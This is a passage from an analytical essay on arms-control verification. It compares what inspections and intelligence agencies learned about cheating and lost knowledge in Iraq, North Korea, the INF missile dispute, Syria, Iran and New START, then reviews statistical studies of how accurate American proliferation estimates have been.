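If Iraq's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had fooled foreign intelligence agencies, they should have found much more once they stopped trusting Iraq. By the time American aircraft began bombing in January 1991, the United States had spent more than five months treating Saddam Hussein as an enemy and compiling targets. Yet it did not bomb the Furat centrifuge plant because it believed the plant was a general industrial facility, according to a Pentagon spokesman whose account appeared in the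 Los Angeles Times (1991). The GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air Campaign* (1997), an audit for Congress, concluded that the intelligence agencies had not identified all of Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. Someone who thinks membership gave Iraq cover could reply that five months is too short to make up for years of low priority, because recruiting agents takes a long time. That is possible, but the wartime failure still shows how little the agencies could find out without relying on the treaty.

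Iraq's membership did not reassure all its neighbours. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha that was due to come under IAEA inspection.

After the war, the Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers. One veteran inspector, interviewed for *Contrasting IAEA Action Team Inspections in Iraq with Safeguards*, from the American national laboratory PNNL, called these "dream conditions for verification". According to the IAEA article, before the war there had been press speculation but "no hard information", and national sources held what little else was known. Governments now gave the inspectors sanitised versions of it.

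Iraq disclosed its nuclear work in stages. On 19 April 1991 it said it had no banned nuclear material. David Kay, who led some of the inspections, recalled in the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* that eight days later Iraq admitted to what the IAEA had already known about before the war. After inspections in May and June, Iraq's foreign minister wrote to the United Nations on 7 July with a history of a "peaceful nuclear programme", according to the British government's Iraq Inquiry. Iraq maintained until 21 October that its Al Atheer site produced materials, then conceded that it had also built the site for work on weapons.

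Membership may have helped Iraq's programme directly. The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* warned that the IAEA, which helps members develop civilian nuclear industries, could inadvertently assist a secret weapons programme. It also complained that countries such as Iraq received relatively few inspections. More inspections could have corrected that weakness, but any help the IAEA gave to a weapons programme would have been a result of membership itself. Nobody can say how much Iraq would have learned or bought as a non-member. Suppliers might have been less willing to sell it reactors, or it might have paid more and carried on.

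Inspections did protect the material they covered. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to divert its inspected reactor fuel to a bomb and finish the weapon before the inspectors could raise the alarm, but the war interrupted the work. Without the treaty, Iraq could have used the fuel at any time.

The IAEA's members concluded that inspectors had to look for what a state had not declared. In PNNL's *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, another veteran said that after Iraq a reform made sense only if it gave a high level of assurance that there were no undeclared activities, even at places the agency already knew. In 1997 the members agreed on the Additional Protocol. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* explains that it widens the information and access a state must provide. Under the protocol, inspectors could have asked at short notice to enter the other three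 quarters of Tuwaitha. It would have helped less with Furat, because no foreign government seems to have known what Furat was. The protocol is also voluntary, so a state with something to hide can refuse to sign it, though a refusal may attract attention.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the same treaty in December 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. In between, it began running a reactor at Yongbyon that could produce plutonium. American satellites had already spotted the reactor under construction, so joining the treaty did not hide it.

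In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. IAEA inspectors took samples at the plant, and laboratories estimated when the plutonium in them had been separated. Reactor plutonium contains an isotope, plutonium-241, that decays into americium. About 4.7% of the isotope decays in the first year and 13.5% within three years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since indicates the date. The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over a period of years.

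American satellite images then suggested that North Korea had disguised two stores of nuclear waste, which would have held evidence of how much plutonium it had made. In February 1993 the IAEA's director, Hans Blix, invoked a rarely used right to ask for a special inspection of both sites, and the United States allowed the agency's governing board to see the pictures. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty.

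The agreement clearly added to what outsiders knew about North Korea's programme. Inspectors could work out how many times plutonium had been separated in the plant, which satellite photographs could not show, but they did not know about the waste stores. North Korea's declaration could be checked against both sources. Without an agreement, American analysts would probably still have suspected a weapons programme, but they would have had little to show other governments beyond photographs of buildings. The damage came from the years without inspections, when North Korea had time to separate plutonium.

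The discovery did not lead to a remedy: inspectors never established how much plutonium North Korea had made, and it tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. This is evidence of weak enforcement, but it does not show that anyone was less well informed because North Korea had joined the treaty.

### A missile tested in two parts

The INF Treaty's inspections had ended years before Russia developed the 9M729. The treaty still banned the United States and Russia from having or testing ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, but they could check each other's compliance only through national technical means and other intelligence.

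In November 2018 Dan Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, publicly described what his agencies had found about Russia's 9M729 missile. The INF Treaty allowed a party to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then tested it from a mobile launcher over shorter distances. Each test could pass as lawful on its own. Coats said Russia probably also expected its work on permitted cruise missiles at the same test site to provide cover.

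This is the best evidence for the cover objection in any of the five cases, because the treaty's exemption made a banned missile harder to recognise. Without the treaty, Russia would have had no reason to divide up the tests, and American analysts would probably have understood the missile sooner. But Russia would also have been free to build as many as it wanted. The treaty kept a whole class of missiles out of Russia's open arsenal for three decades.

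Such exemptions are common. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence noted in 1994 that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member keep up to one metric ton of agents such as nerve gas for permitted purposes, including research on protection, and that any such exception makes monitoring harder.

Baker counts the 9M729 missile as a success for the INF Treaty's monitoring, since the system detected an attempt to develop a banned weapon. The credit belongs mainly to American intelligence, which would have watched Russian missile tests without the treaty. The treaty contributed the definition that made the tests a violation. The Foreign Service Journal's article blamed the end of inspections, but inspectors had been allowed to visit only the sites on the treaty's list and one missile assembly plant, and a different company made the 9M729. The inspections might well have missed the missile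 even if they had continued unchanged. A right to visit suspect sites would have been more useful.

Inspections would have helped most with persuasion. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014, but withheld details to protect its sources. Russia denied the charge and asked for proof, and NATO's members did not jointly endorse the American finding until December 2018. American intelligence agencies had their answer for most of those years, but Washington lacked evidence it could show others, which inspectors could have supplied.

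### Syria's changing declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of an American attack, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction under OPCW supervision. The United States and Russia had estimated roughly 1,000 tonnes, so they learned of a larger stockpile from the declaration than from their own intelligence. Ships had removed the last of the declared chemicals by June 2014.

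The OPCW set up a team to check the declaration, which kept finding gaps. The team's samples contained traces of agents that Syria had not declared, and Syria repeatedly revised its declaration without resolving the discrepancies. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators for the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. After the government fell in December 2024, the new authorities promised to cooperate, and OPCW inspectors began visiting sites that Syria had never declared.

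Syria is a rare case that shows whether an agreement made the other side less watchful. In January 2017 Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, said in a radio interview that Syria had "verifiably" given up its chemical stockpile. Almost a year earlier, James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, had told Congress that Syria had not declared everything. Intelligence analysts had stayed suspicious, while a senior official who wanted credit for the deal had sounded too confident. Dick Cheney had predicted such false confidence when he opposed the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it appeared among politicians and not in the agencies. It did not spare Syria from punishment, since the United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun.

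Nobody knows how Syria would have behaved without the agreement. American air strikes in 2013 might have destroyed some of its chemicals, or Syria might have kept and used them all. But outsiders would probably have known less about its weapons programme, because inspectors would have had no declaration to test and no right to take samples at Syrian facilities.

### Cheating that nobody has found

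Lack of access explains most of what outsiders missed in these five cases, and the respectability of membership explains some of the delay and confusion. But all five cheaters were discovered, which limits what the cases can show. Suppose that 20 members run secret programmes and that membership cuts the chance of each becoming known from 80% to 40%. Eight would become known instead of 16. A historian who studied those eight would find that outsiders eventually discovered the programme in every case, and would not know about the 12 that stayed hidden.

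Baker reports that the strongest monitoring systems in nuclear arms control, including the one that uses the Additional Protocol, have had no known major failures. However, an undiscovered failure would leave the same record. The record can also be biased against agreements, because when inspections persuade a government not to start a programme, there is usually no scandal to investigate and often no document recording the decision.

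Two of the discoveries depended on events that no agreement could have arranged. Pasechnik's defection exposed the size of the Soviet programme, and Iraq's defeat opened its secret sites. Without the war, inspectors might have gone on reporting no violations at Tuwaitha for years. States outside agreements have kept secrets too. South Africa built six nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Foreign governments suspected a programme but learned the number only when President F. W. de Klerk announced it in 1993. Statistical studies can compare members with non-members more systematically, but they too rely on programmes that have been discovered.

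Even the Soviet case is unresolved. Russian officials again deny that the programme was offensive, and the military's biological institutes remain closed to outsiders. Zilinskas thinks elements of the old programme may have survived there. Russia is still a member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no inspectors.

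## What was lost when monitoring stopped

When an agreement's monitoring ends, governments have to rely on their own intelligence, and outsiders can then see part of what those governments would have known without the agreement. Weapons inspectors left Iraq in 1998. Iran cut back inspectors' access in 2021 and closed most sites to them after Israel and the United States bombed it in 2025. American inspectors have not visited a Russian nuclear base since early 2020. Iraq gives the most complete comparison, because an occupying army later searched the country and established what had been there.

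### Iraq without inspectors

In April 1991, the Security Council resolution that set the terms for ending the Gulf War required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missile with a range above 150 km. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest. By 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, and had accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud-type missiles that Iraq had imported. The IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still make a useful quantity of material for a bomb.

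UNSCOM did its best detective work on biological weapons, which Iraq denied ever having made. Inspectors learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, although its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 it admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin. Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected the next month, and Iraq then admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

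The inspectors left on 16 December 1998, hours before American and British aircraft began bombing Iraq for obstructing them. No weapons inspectors returned for almost four years. In March 2002 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, called its intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". Six months later Tony Blair wrote in the foreword to a public dossier that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The American agencies' National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 was nearly as confident.

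| | Inspectors by 1998 | American estimate, October 2002 | Inspectors by March 2003 | Post-war survey, 2004 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear | No remaining capability found | Rebuilding, with a bomb probable within the decade | No sign of revival | Programme ended in 1991 |
| Chemical | 690 tonnes of agent destroyed, some munitions unaccounted for | 100 to 500 tonnes of agent, much of it new | A few empty warheads | Stocks destroyed in 1991, no new production found |
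| Biological | Main plant destroyed in 1996, amounts of anthrax uncertain | Active, and mostly larger than before 1991 | No weapons found | Abandoned by about 1996 |
| Missiles | All but two imported Scuds accounted for | Up to a few dozen Scud types hidden | A newer missile exceeded the permitted range | No Scuds left, longer-range designs under way |

The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about these weapons. The missile estimate stands out because the inspectors had left a nearly complete count. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the agencies raised a false alarm. Critics of agreements mostly worry about missed cheating, but after the inspectors left Iraq, the agencies confidently accused a state that had no stockpile of the kind they described.

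Some of the error came from the inspectors' records. UNSCOM had listed weapons whose destruction Iraq could not prove, and analysts tended to assume they still existed. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors after they returned, told the Security Council in January 2003 that one Iraqi document implied that 6,500 chemical bombs, holding about 1,000 tonnes of agent, were unaccounted for. The next month he warned against jumping to the conclusion that such items existed. Iraq had destroyed much of its stock in secret in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not easily show that it was telling the truth.

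In July 2004 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence identified another cause, which supports the critics' case. American agencies had relied too heavily on the UN inspectors and had not built up enough sources of their own to replace them. After 1998 they had no human source in Iraq reporting on its banned weapons. The United States did not notice how much this reliance mattered until the inspectors had gone. Goss feared something similar when he warned that monitoring the chemical convention would use up scarce intelligence effort.

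Britain's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), led by Lord Butler, found that overreaction to earlier mistakes had influenced assessments. Analysts who had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 did not want to do so again.

### What the inspectors found in four months

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 under UNMOVIC, the body that had replaced UNSCOM. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors, before inspections ended in March 2003. It found some empty chemical warheads and ruled that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly farther than allowed. Iraq destroyed about 70 of these missiles under supervision before the war began.

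The inspectors also tested the agencies' evidence. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March that he had "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapon programme". His staff had concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq was importing were probably for rockets, whereas most American agencies thought they were for enriching uranium. The IAEA had also found that some documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were forged. Blix told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that his teams had visited around thirty sites that intelligence services had suggested and found no weapons of mass destruction. He thought London and Washington should have realised that their sources were poor.

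Yet a government that was already almost certain had some reason to stay suspicious. Suppose an official thought it 90% likely that Iraq had banned weapons, and that inspectors had a 50% chance of finding some within four months if so. In 1,000 such cases, inspectors would find nothing in 450 of the 900 where Iraq was armed and in all 100 where it was not. The chance that Iraq was armed would therefore fall only to 450/550, or 82%. Two more such periods without a discovery would have lowered it to 69% and then 53%, if the chance of finding weapons in each period was independent. The calculation shows how much the extra months Blix had asked for could have mattered. It also shows how much damage the four years without inspectors did, since officials' certainty grew during that time.

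The Iraq Inquiry concluded in 2016 that ministers had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. This was a political as well as an intelligence failure, and better monitoring might not have prevented the war.

The Iraq Survey Group, which settled the matter, cost far more than inspections. It had more than a thousand staff, free movement in an occupied country and custody of many of the people who had run the programmes. Its *Comprehensive Report* (2004) found that Saddam wanted to be able to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, and that he kept up some ambiguity about his weapons partly to deter Iran. Neither the inspectors nor the intelligence agencies could have established his intentions by counting weapons. American troops also found about 5,000 old chemical shells between 2004 and 2011, according to The New York Times. The shells dated from before 1991 and many were corroded,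 but they show that UNSCOM had not accounted for everything. UNSCOM's account was still much more accurate than the October 2002 estimate.

### Spying through the inspection teams

UNSCOM depended on governments for staff, equipment and tips, and an American U-2 photographed sites for it. From 1996 some inspectors carried radio scanners to overhear the Iraqi guards who moved documents out of buildings before inspections. British, Israeli and American specialists helped decode the recordings. UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation and could defend it, because Iraq was hiding things they had a mandate to find.

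In March 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had, for about three years, placed agents and hidden equipment in the inspection effort and listened to Iraqi military communications that had nothing to do with banned weapons. Some of the equipment was in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. According to the Post, the United States had not told UNSCOM that it was using the agency as cover.

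For years Iraq had accused inspectors of spying, and the revelations showed that it had been partly right. The revelations discredited UNSCOM among Security Council members that already wanted to ease the pressure on Iraq. In December 1999 the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose staff worked for the United Nations instead of being on loan from their governments. Russia, China and France abstained, and Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors until September 2002. Blix accepted tips from intelligence agencies but insisted that UNMOVIC give them no information in return.

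The espionage did not end the inspections by itself. Iraq had stopped cooperating in 1998, before the newspapers published the details, and in the early years it had its own weapons secrets to protect. But the scandal made it harder for the Council to agree on sending inspectors back. The United States heard more of Saddam's military communications for about three years than it otherwise would have, then spent almost four years with neither the listening posts nor the inspectors. Whoever approved the operation apparently assumed the inspectors would keep their access whatever happened.

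Coe and Vaynman's model predicts that a state will refuse access if inspectors can use it for military advantage. The espionage conducted through UNSCOM in Iraq also affected other states, since any government deciding whether to admit inspectors could cite it as a precedent.

### Iran: from counting to guessing

In Iran, exiles and intelligence services exposed the secret sites, and inspectors established what was in them. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group, announced in August 2002 that Iran was building a nuclear plant at Natanz. American intelligence was reportedly already watching the site. ElBaradei visited in February 2003 and saw about 160 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and halls meant for more than 50,000. Building the plant in secret had not in itself broken Iran's agreement with the IAEA, which then required Iran to report a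 new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. By taking samples and pressing for records, inspectors found that Iran had broken the agreement in other ways, including testing centrifuges with undeclared uranium.

Iran then accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. It renounced the rule in 2007. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building another enrichment plant, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, inside a mountain at Fordow. American officials said they had followed the work for years. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant a few days before the announcement, apparently because it had discovered that the Americans knew.

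The 2015 nuclear deal let inspectors monitor much more of Iran's nuclear program. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of it. Inspectors could follow uranium from the mine and centrifuge parts from the workshop, so a secret plant would have needed its own secret supply of both. In 2017 Yukiya Amano, who then ran the IAEA, said its inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran and had fitted about 2,000 seals. Inspectors still needed intelligence. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iran's old weapons work from a Tehran warehouse, and an Israeli tip led inspectors to another building, where they found traces of undeclared uranium.

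The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, and Iran reduced inspectors' access in stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol. It let the IAEA's cameras keep running for a while but withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it began removing 27 cameras. In remarks that Crisis Group reproduced, the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told his board that the agency's confidence that it could keep track "had been declining over time".

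Inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants until the morning of 13 June 2025, so the two parts of the programme can be compared within one country. The agency knew almost to the kilogram how much uranium Iran had enriched to 60%, but it could not count the centrifuges because it had not been inside the workshops since 2021. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report of 4 June, put the stock at 440.9 kg when the bombing began, of which inspectors had physically verified 432.9 kg. The agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from operating records. By the agency's measure, the whole stock was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, so the unverified part was enough for about a fifth of one weapon.

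Israel's attack began on that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors. Some inspections resumed at sites that had not been bombed, but new American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 interrupted them again. Since then inspectors have checked only the Bushehr power station, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, which reported a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany that November.

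| | Last known position | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg, June 2025 | Unverified, with about 200 kg thought to be in tunnels at Isfahan |
| Uranium hexafluoride enriched up to 20% | 8,599.6 kg, June 2025 | Whereabouts unknown |
| Centrifuges | Parts and assembly under watch until February 2021 | No inventory |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared the day before the bombing | Exact location, condition and contents unknown |

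Grossi gave the figure of about 200 kg in March, when he said that slightly more than that was probably still in the Isfahan tunnels and that some was at Natanz. If he is right, that leaves around 240 kg, or more than five weapons' worth, whose location he has described less precisely. The Korea Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) gives his estimate and reports that most people believe the two surviving underground enrichment plants are out of action. The gap in knowledge about the Isfahan plant is especially unlucky because inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

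Missing centrifuges matter more when a state already has highly enriched uranium. Enriching uranium from 60% to the 90% that weapons designers prefer takes little more work. By the standard formula, turning 44 kg at 60% into 25 kg at 90% takes about 56 units of enrichment work if the leftover uranium is 20% enriched. Starting from natural uranium would take about 4,800 units. One cascade of 174 of Iran's better machines, each doing about five units a year, could do the 60% to 90% step in a little over three weeks. A hidden workshop could hold that many, so it is very hard to judge how close Iran is to a bomb without knowing whether it has a few hundred working machines or several thousand.

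Intelligence agencies have filled some of the gap. In July 2026, *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges Into Pickaxe Mountain* (Hindustan Times) reported that Israel believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into a deep tunnel complex the previous autumn. David Albright, whose institute studies satellite pictures of the site, called this plausible. The claim could be right, but nobody without access to the tunnels could check it, and Benjamin Netanyahu was then urging Donald Trump to resume full-scale attacks. The month before, *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relayed a CNN report that American intelligence had seen Iran collapsing tunnels and mining the approaches to its uranium. Agencies that can see this would probably also notice if Iran began digging the uranium out.

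The IAEA itself now depends on commercial satellite pictures. In February 2026 it wrote to Iran about regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where the uranium had been, but the pictures could not show what the vehicles carried. Inspectors could have found out by opening and weighing the containers.

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily. After the first bombing, US agencies disagreed about the damage. A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment suggested a delay of a few months, while the CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild key facilities. Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that in November 2026 the State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work.

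Iran complained that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy for Washington, and Grossi promised to protect confidential information. Iran also accuses Israel and the United States of using inspectors' findings as legal cover for their attacks. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, one day before Israel struck. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, an Arabic report from that November, a deputy foreign minister said the agency probably wanted to visit the bombed sites to see how well American weapons had worked. There is no public evidence that inspectors passed on targets. But inspectors at those sites would learn which bombs had failed, and the governments that dropped the bombs could read their reports, so Iran has a reason to refuse them access even if it has no secret programme.

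On 17 June 2026, Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum that called for Iran to dilute its stock under IAEA supervision as part of a final agreement. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to the Iranian news site Tabnak's version of the IAEA's November report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

### New START: warheads that satellites cannot count

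Under New START, the United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections between 2011 and the start of the Covid pandemic, almost exactly the full quota for nine years. By early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about missiles and bombers. They paused inspections in March 2020. In August 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation in February 2023 but said Russia would keep to the limits. The United States then stopped sharing its own data, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

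Satellite images can show how many silos, submarines and bombers a country has, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads on 540 deployed missiles and bombers, one warhead below the limit. Adding a single warhead to each of 150 missiles would have raised the total by almost 10% without changing how the bases looked from above. Inspectors used to guard against this by choosing a missile and counting its warheads.

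In 2019, before monitoring stopped, Vice Admiral David Kriete, deputy commander of the American forces that would fight a nuclear war, said the United States would have to find other ways to fill the gaps if it lost the treaty's verification. He did not estimate the cost. In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office calculated that, if the treaty lapsed, the United States might spend anywhere from nothing extra on weapons, if it kept its existing plans, to more than $400 billion for the most ambitious return to the limits of the 1991 treaty. Those figures cover missiles, submarines and bombers, not the cost of replacing the inspectors. They suggest that most of the money would go to those weapons if uncertainty about Russia led the United States to build more.

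In Fox News' *World enters uncharted era as US-Russia nuclear treaty expires* (2026), Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists said that without inspections and data exchanges, countries were left with national technical means. The article connected this to worst-case planning.

The evidence from the years without inspections partly supports the view that satellites are enough. In January 2024 the State Department told Congress that it could not confirm Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2023. It said Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number, but it had high confidence that Russia had not done so on a large scale. In January 2026 it again estimated that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits, according to CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*. Almost six years after the last inspection, American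 intelligence could still meet something close to Nitze's standard. But it had lost the ability to notice a small violation, which Baker's standard also covered.

Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, without reviving the inspections. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told senators in February 2026 that this was a viable option. She was evidently willing to rely for a year on satellites and other intelligence, as the early American and Soviet limits on missile launchers had done entirely. Trump refused the offer and called New START "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated", according to The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Russia had plainly violated the inspection rules, but Trump's State Department did not claim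 that it had grossly violated the limits.

Satellites are better at replacing inspections when the limit is a cap on launchers, or a large cap on warheads with some slack. They would be much less useful if the two countries agreed to keep only a few hundred warheads each, because 150 extra would then change the balance.

Inspections also left some disputes unresolved. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), an account in Russian state media, describes how Russia complained for years that the United States had not properly converted 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52 bombers that it no longer counted. The two sides disagreed about whether the conversion was irreversible, and more visits could not settle this while they also disagreed about what counted as proof.

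The treaty's expiry also ended its promises not to interfere with satellites or hide forces from them, so what national intelligence can learn on its own could also shrink. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

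### What a comparison of before and after leaves out

Monitoring usually stops when relations are already getting worse. Iraq was about to come under attack, Iran had seen the United States abandon the nuclear deal, and Russia was at war in Ukraine. The suspected state then has more reason to hide things, and the other side has more reason to search for them. Both might do less in peacetime with no agreement. These cases therefore cannot show what an agency would typically know about a rival that had never signed an agreement, and it is unclear whether the agency would know more or less than it did in these cases.

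Some knowledge from inspections remains useful after they stop. American analysts looking at a Russian missile base in 2026 benefit from nine years of inspections by their colleagues. The IAEA can say that 440.9 kg of Iran's enriched uranium is unaccounted for only because its inspectors had weighed most of it. Intelligence is therefore better after inspections end than it would have been without them, but the advantage shrinks as the information ages. In Iraq, old knowledge also did harm, because analysts treated UNSCOM's list of unresolved questions as a list of weapons.

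The Senate committee's finding about missing human sources, however, suggests that intelligence may be worse in the years after an inspection system collapses than it would have been with no agreement. Had there been no inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s, the CIA might have recruited its own agents and been better prepared in 2002. Iran is harder to assess because bombs also destroyed some of what the inspectors had been counting. Even an agency with perfect records up to 12 June 2025 would have been uncertain about what was in the rubble.

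Finally, the inspectors also relied on intelligence. In Iran, for instance, the IAEA followed up leads from Israel and others. In the earlier 1,000-building example, a tip raised the inspectors' yearly chance of finding a covert project from 2% to 32%. If the inspectors leave, that chance falls to zero even though the agencies still have the tip, so all 32 percentage points look like the inspectors' contribution. If the agencies had stopped sending tips instead, the chance would have fallen to 2%, and 30 of the 32 points would have looked like the agencies' contribution.

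## Statistical studies of membership, cheating and intelligence error

Historians tend to study hidden weapons programmes in which something went wrong, so their cases cannot show how often intelligence agencies are right. A single estimate is also hard to grade. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials, gives the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, and only a large number of such judgements can show which is more common. Several political scientists have collected judgements and outcomes on nuclear weapons, which dozens of states have considered acquiring and most have promised not to acquire.

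### How accurate American estimates were

*Misestimation* (2014), by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examines how well American agencies had judged foreign nuclear programmes. An early conference version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 states and found far more overestimates than underestimates or correct estimates. By 2010 Montgomery had counted nine overestimates in 16 cases, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, as Koch reported in *Weapons grade*, a University of Chicago magazine article. With so few cases, that count is consistent with a true overestimation rate anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

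Montgomery thought the estimates followed policy. He cited American warnings about North Korean uranium enrichment, which he considered dubious and which grew more ominous as relations worsened in the early 2000s. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working hall of centrifuges. The earlier warnings may still have exaggerated its progress, but a score for intelligence can change when new facts come out.

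These figures only roughly measure what agencies know without an agreement, though they are often used that way, because Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea had all joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sample also includes only states thought to have pursued weapons, so it shows how well analysts judged a programme's progress but not how often they suspected a state that had no programme.

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, comes closer to measuring how accurate intelligence is without an agreement. He collected American judgements from 1957 to 1966 about whether particular countries intended to get nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, although some of these countries had accepted American controls on the nuclear technology they bought. Of the 199 judgements clear enough to test, close to 80% were correct. About a fifth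 of all the judgements he found were too vague to test.

The online appendix counts predictions that a state would seek weapons separately from predictions that it would not. These counts provide real values for the two rates that were invented for the earlier worked example. An "alarm" here is a judgement that a state was more likely than not to seek weapons.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
| --- | --- | --- |
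| Alarms when the state did seek weapons | 14 of 18 (78%) | 43 of 56 (77%) |
| Alarms when it did not | 18 of 25 (72%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| A 20% suspicion after an alarm | 21% | 71% |
| A 20% suspicion after no alarm | 17% | 6% |

In the late 1950s American analysts suspected almost every country of wanting nuclear weapons. They identified most of the states that did, but their suspicion was very weak evidence, because they were about as likely to suspect states that did not, such as Canada or Belgium. By the 1960s they were just as likely to detect a state that wanted weapons, and their false alarm rate had fallen by eight ninths. In Miller's regression, which controls for alliances, type of government and recent disputes, a 1960s judgement is 40 percentage points more likely to be right than a 1950s one, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 55 points.

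Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. Their estimates had improved by 1960, three years before the first test ban, so no arms control treaty explains the improvement. New satellites probably don't explain it either, since they mostly photographed countries other than the ones on which the estimates improved. National intelligence can therefore get much better without an agreement, and someone who compares an agency's record before and after a treaty may credit the treaty with progress that would have happened anyway.

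He also tested a version of the cover objection. If states had responded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty by hiding more, American estimates should have become less accurate once it was in force. He scored an estimate from 1974, four years after the treaty took effect, and found that 89% of its judgements were correct. This is mildly reassuring, but it is only one document, and later estimates are hard to compare because they used a shorter forecasting period.

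The overall success rate depends heavily on which cases a study includes, because easy predictions, such as that Norway will not build a bomb, raise it. Montgomery's sample leaves out such cases, which is one reason intelligence agencies look so much worse in his study than in Miller's.

### When promises misled analysts

None of these counts isolates what an agreement contributed. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* (Bollfrass, 2021) studies this directly by comparing American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. Because it covers only two countries, the study is closer to history than to statistics, but it examines how analysts treated a state's promises.

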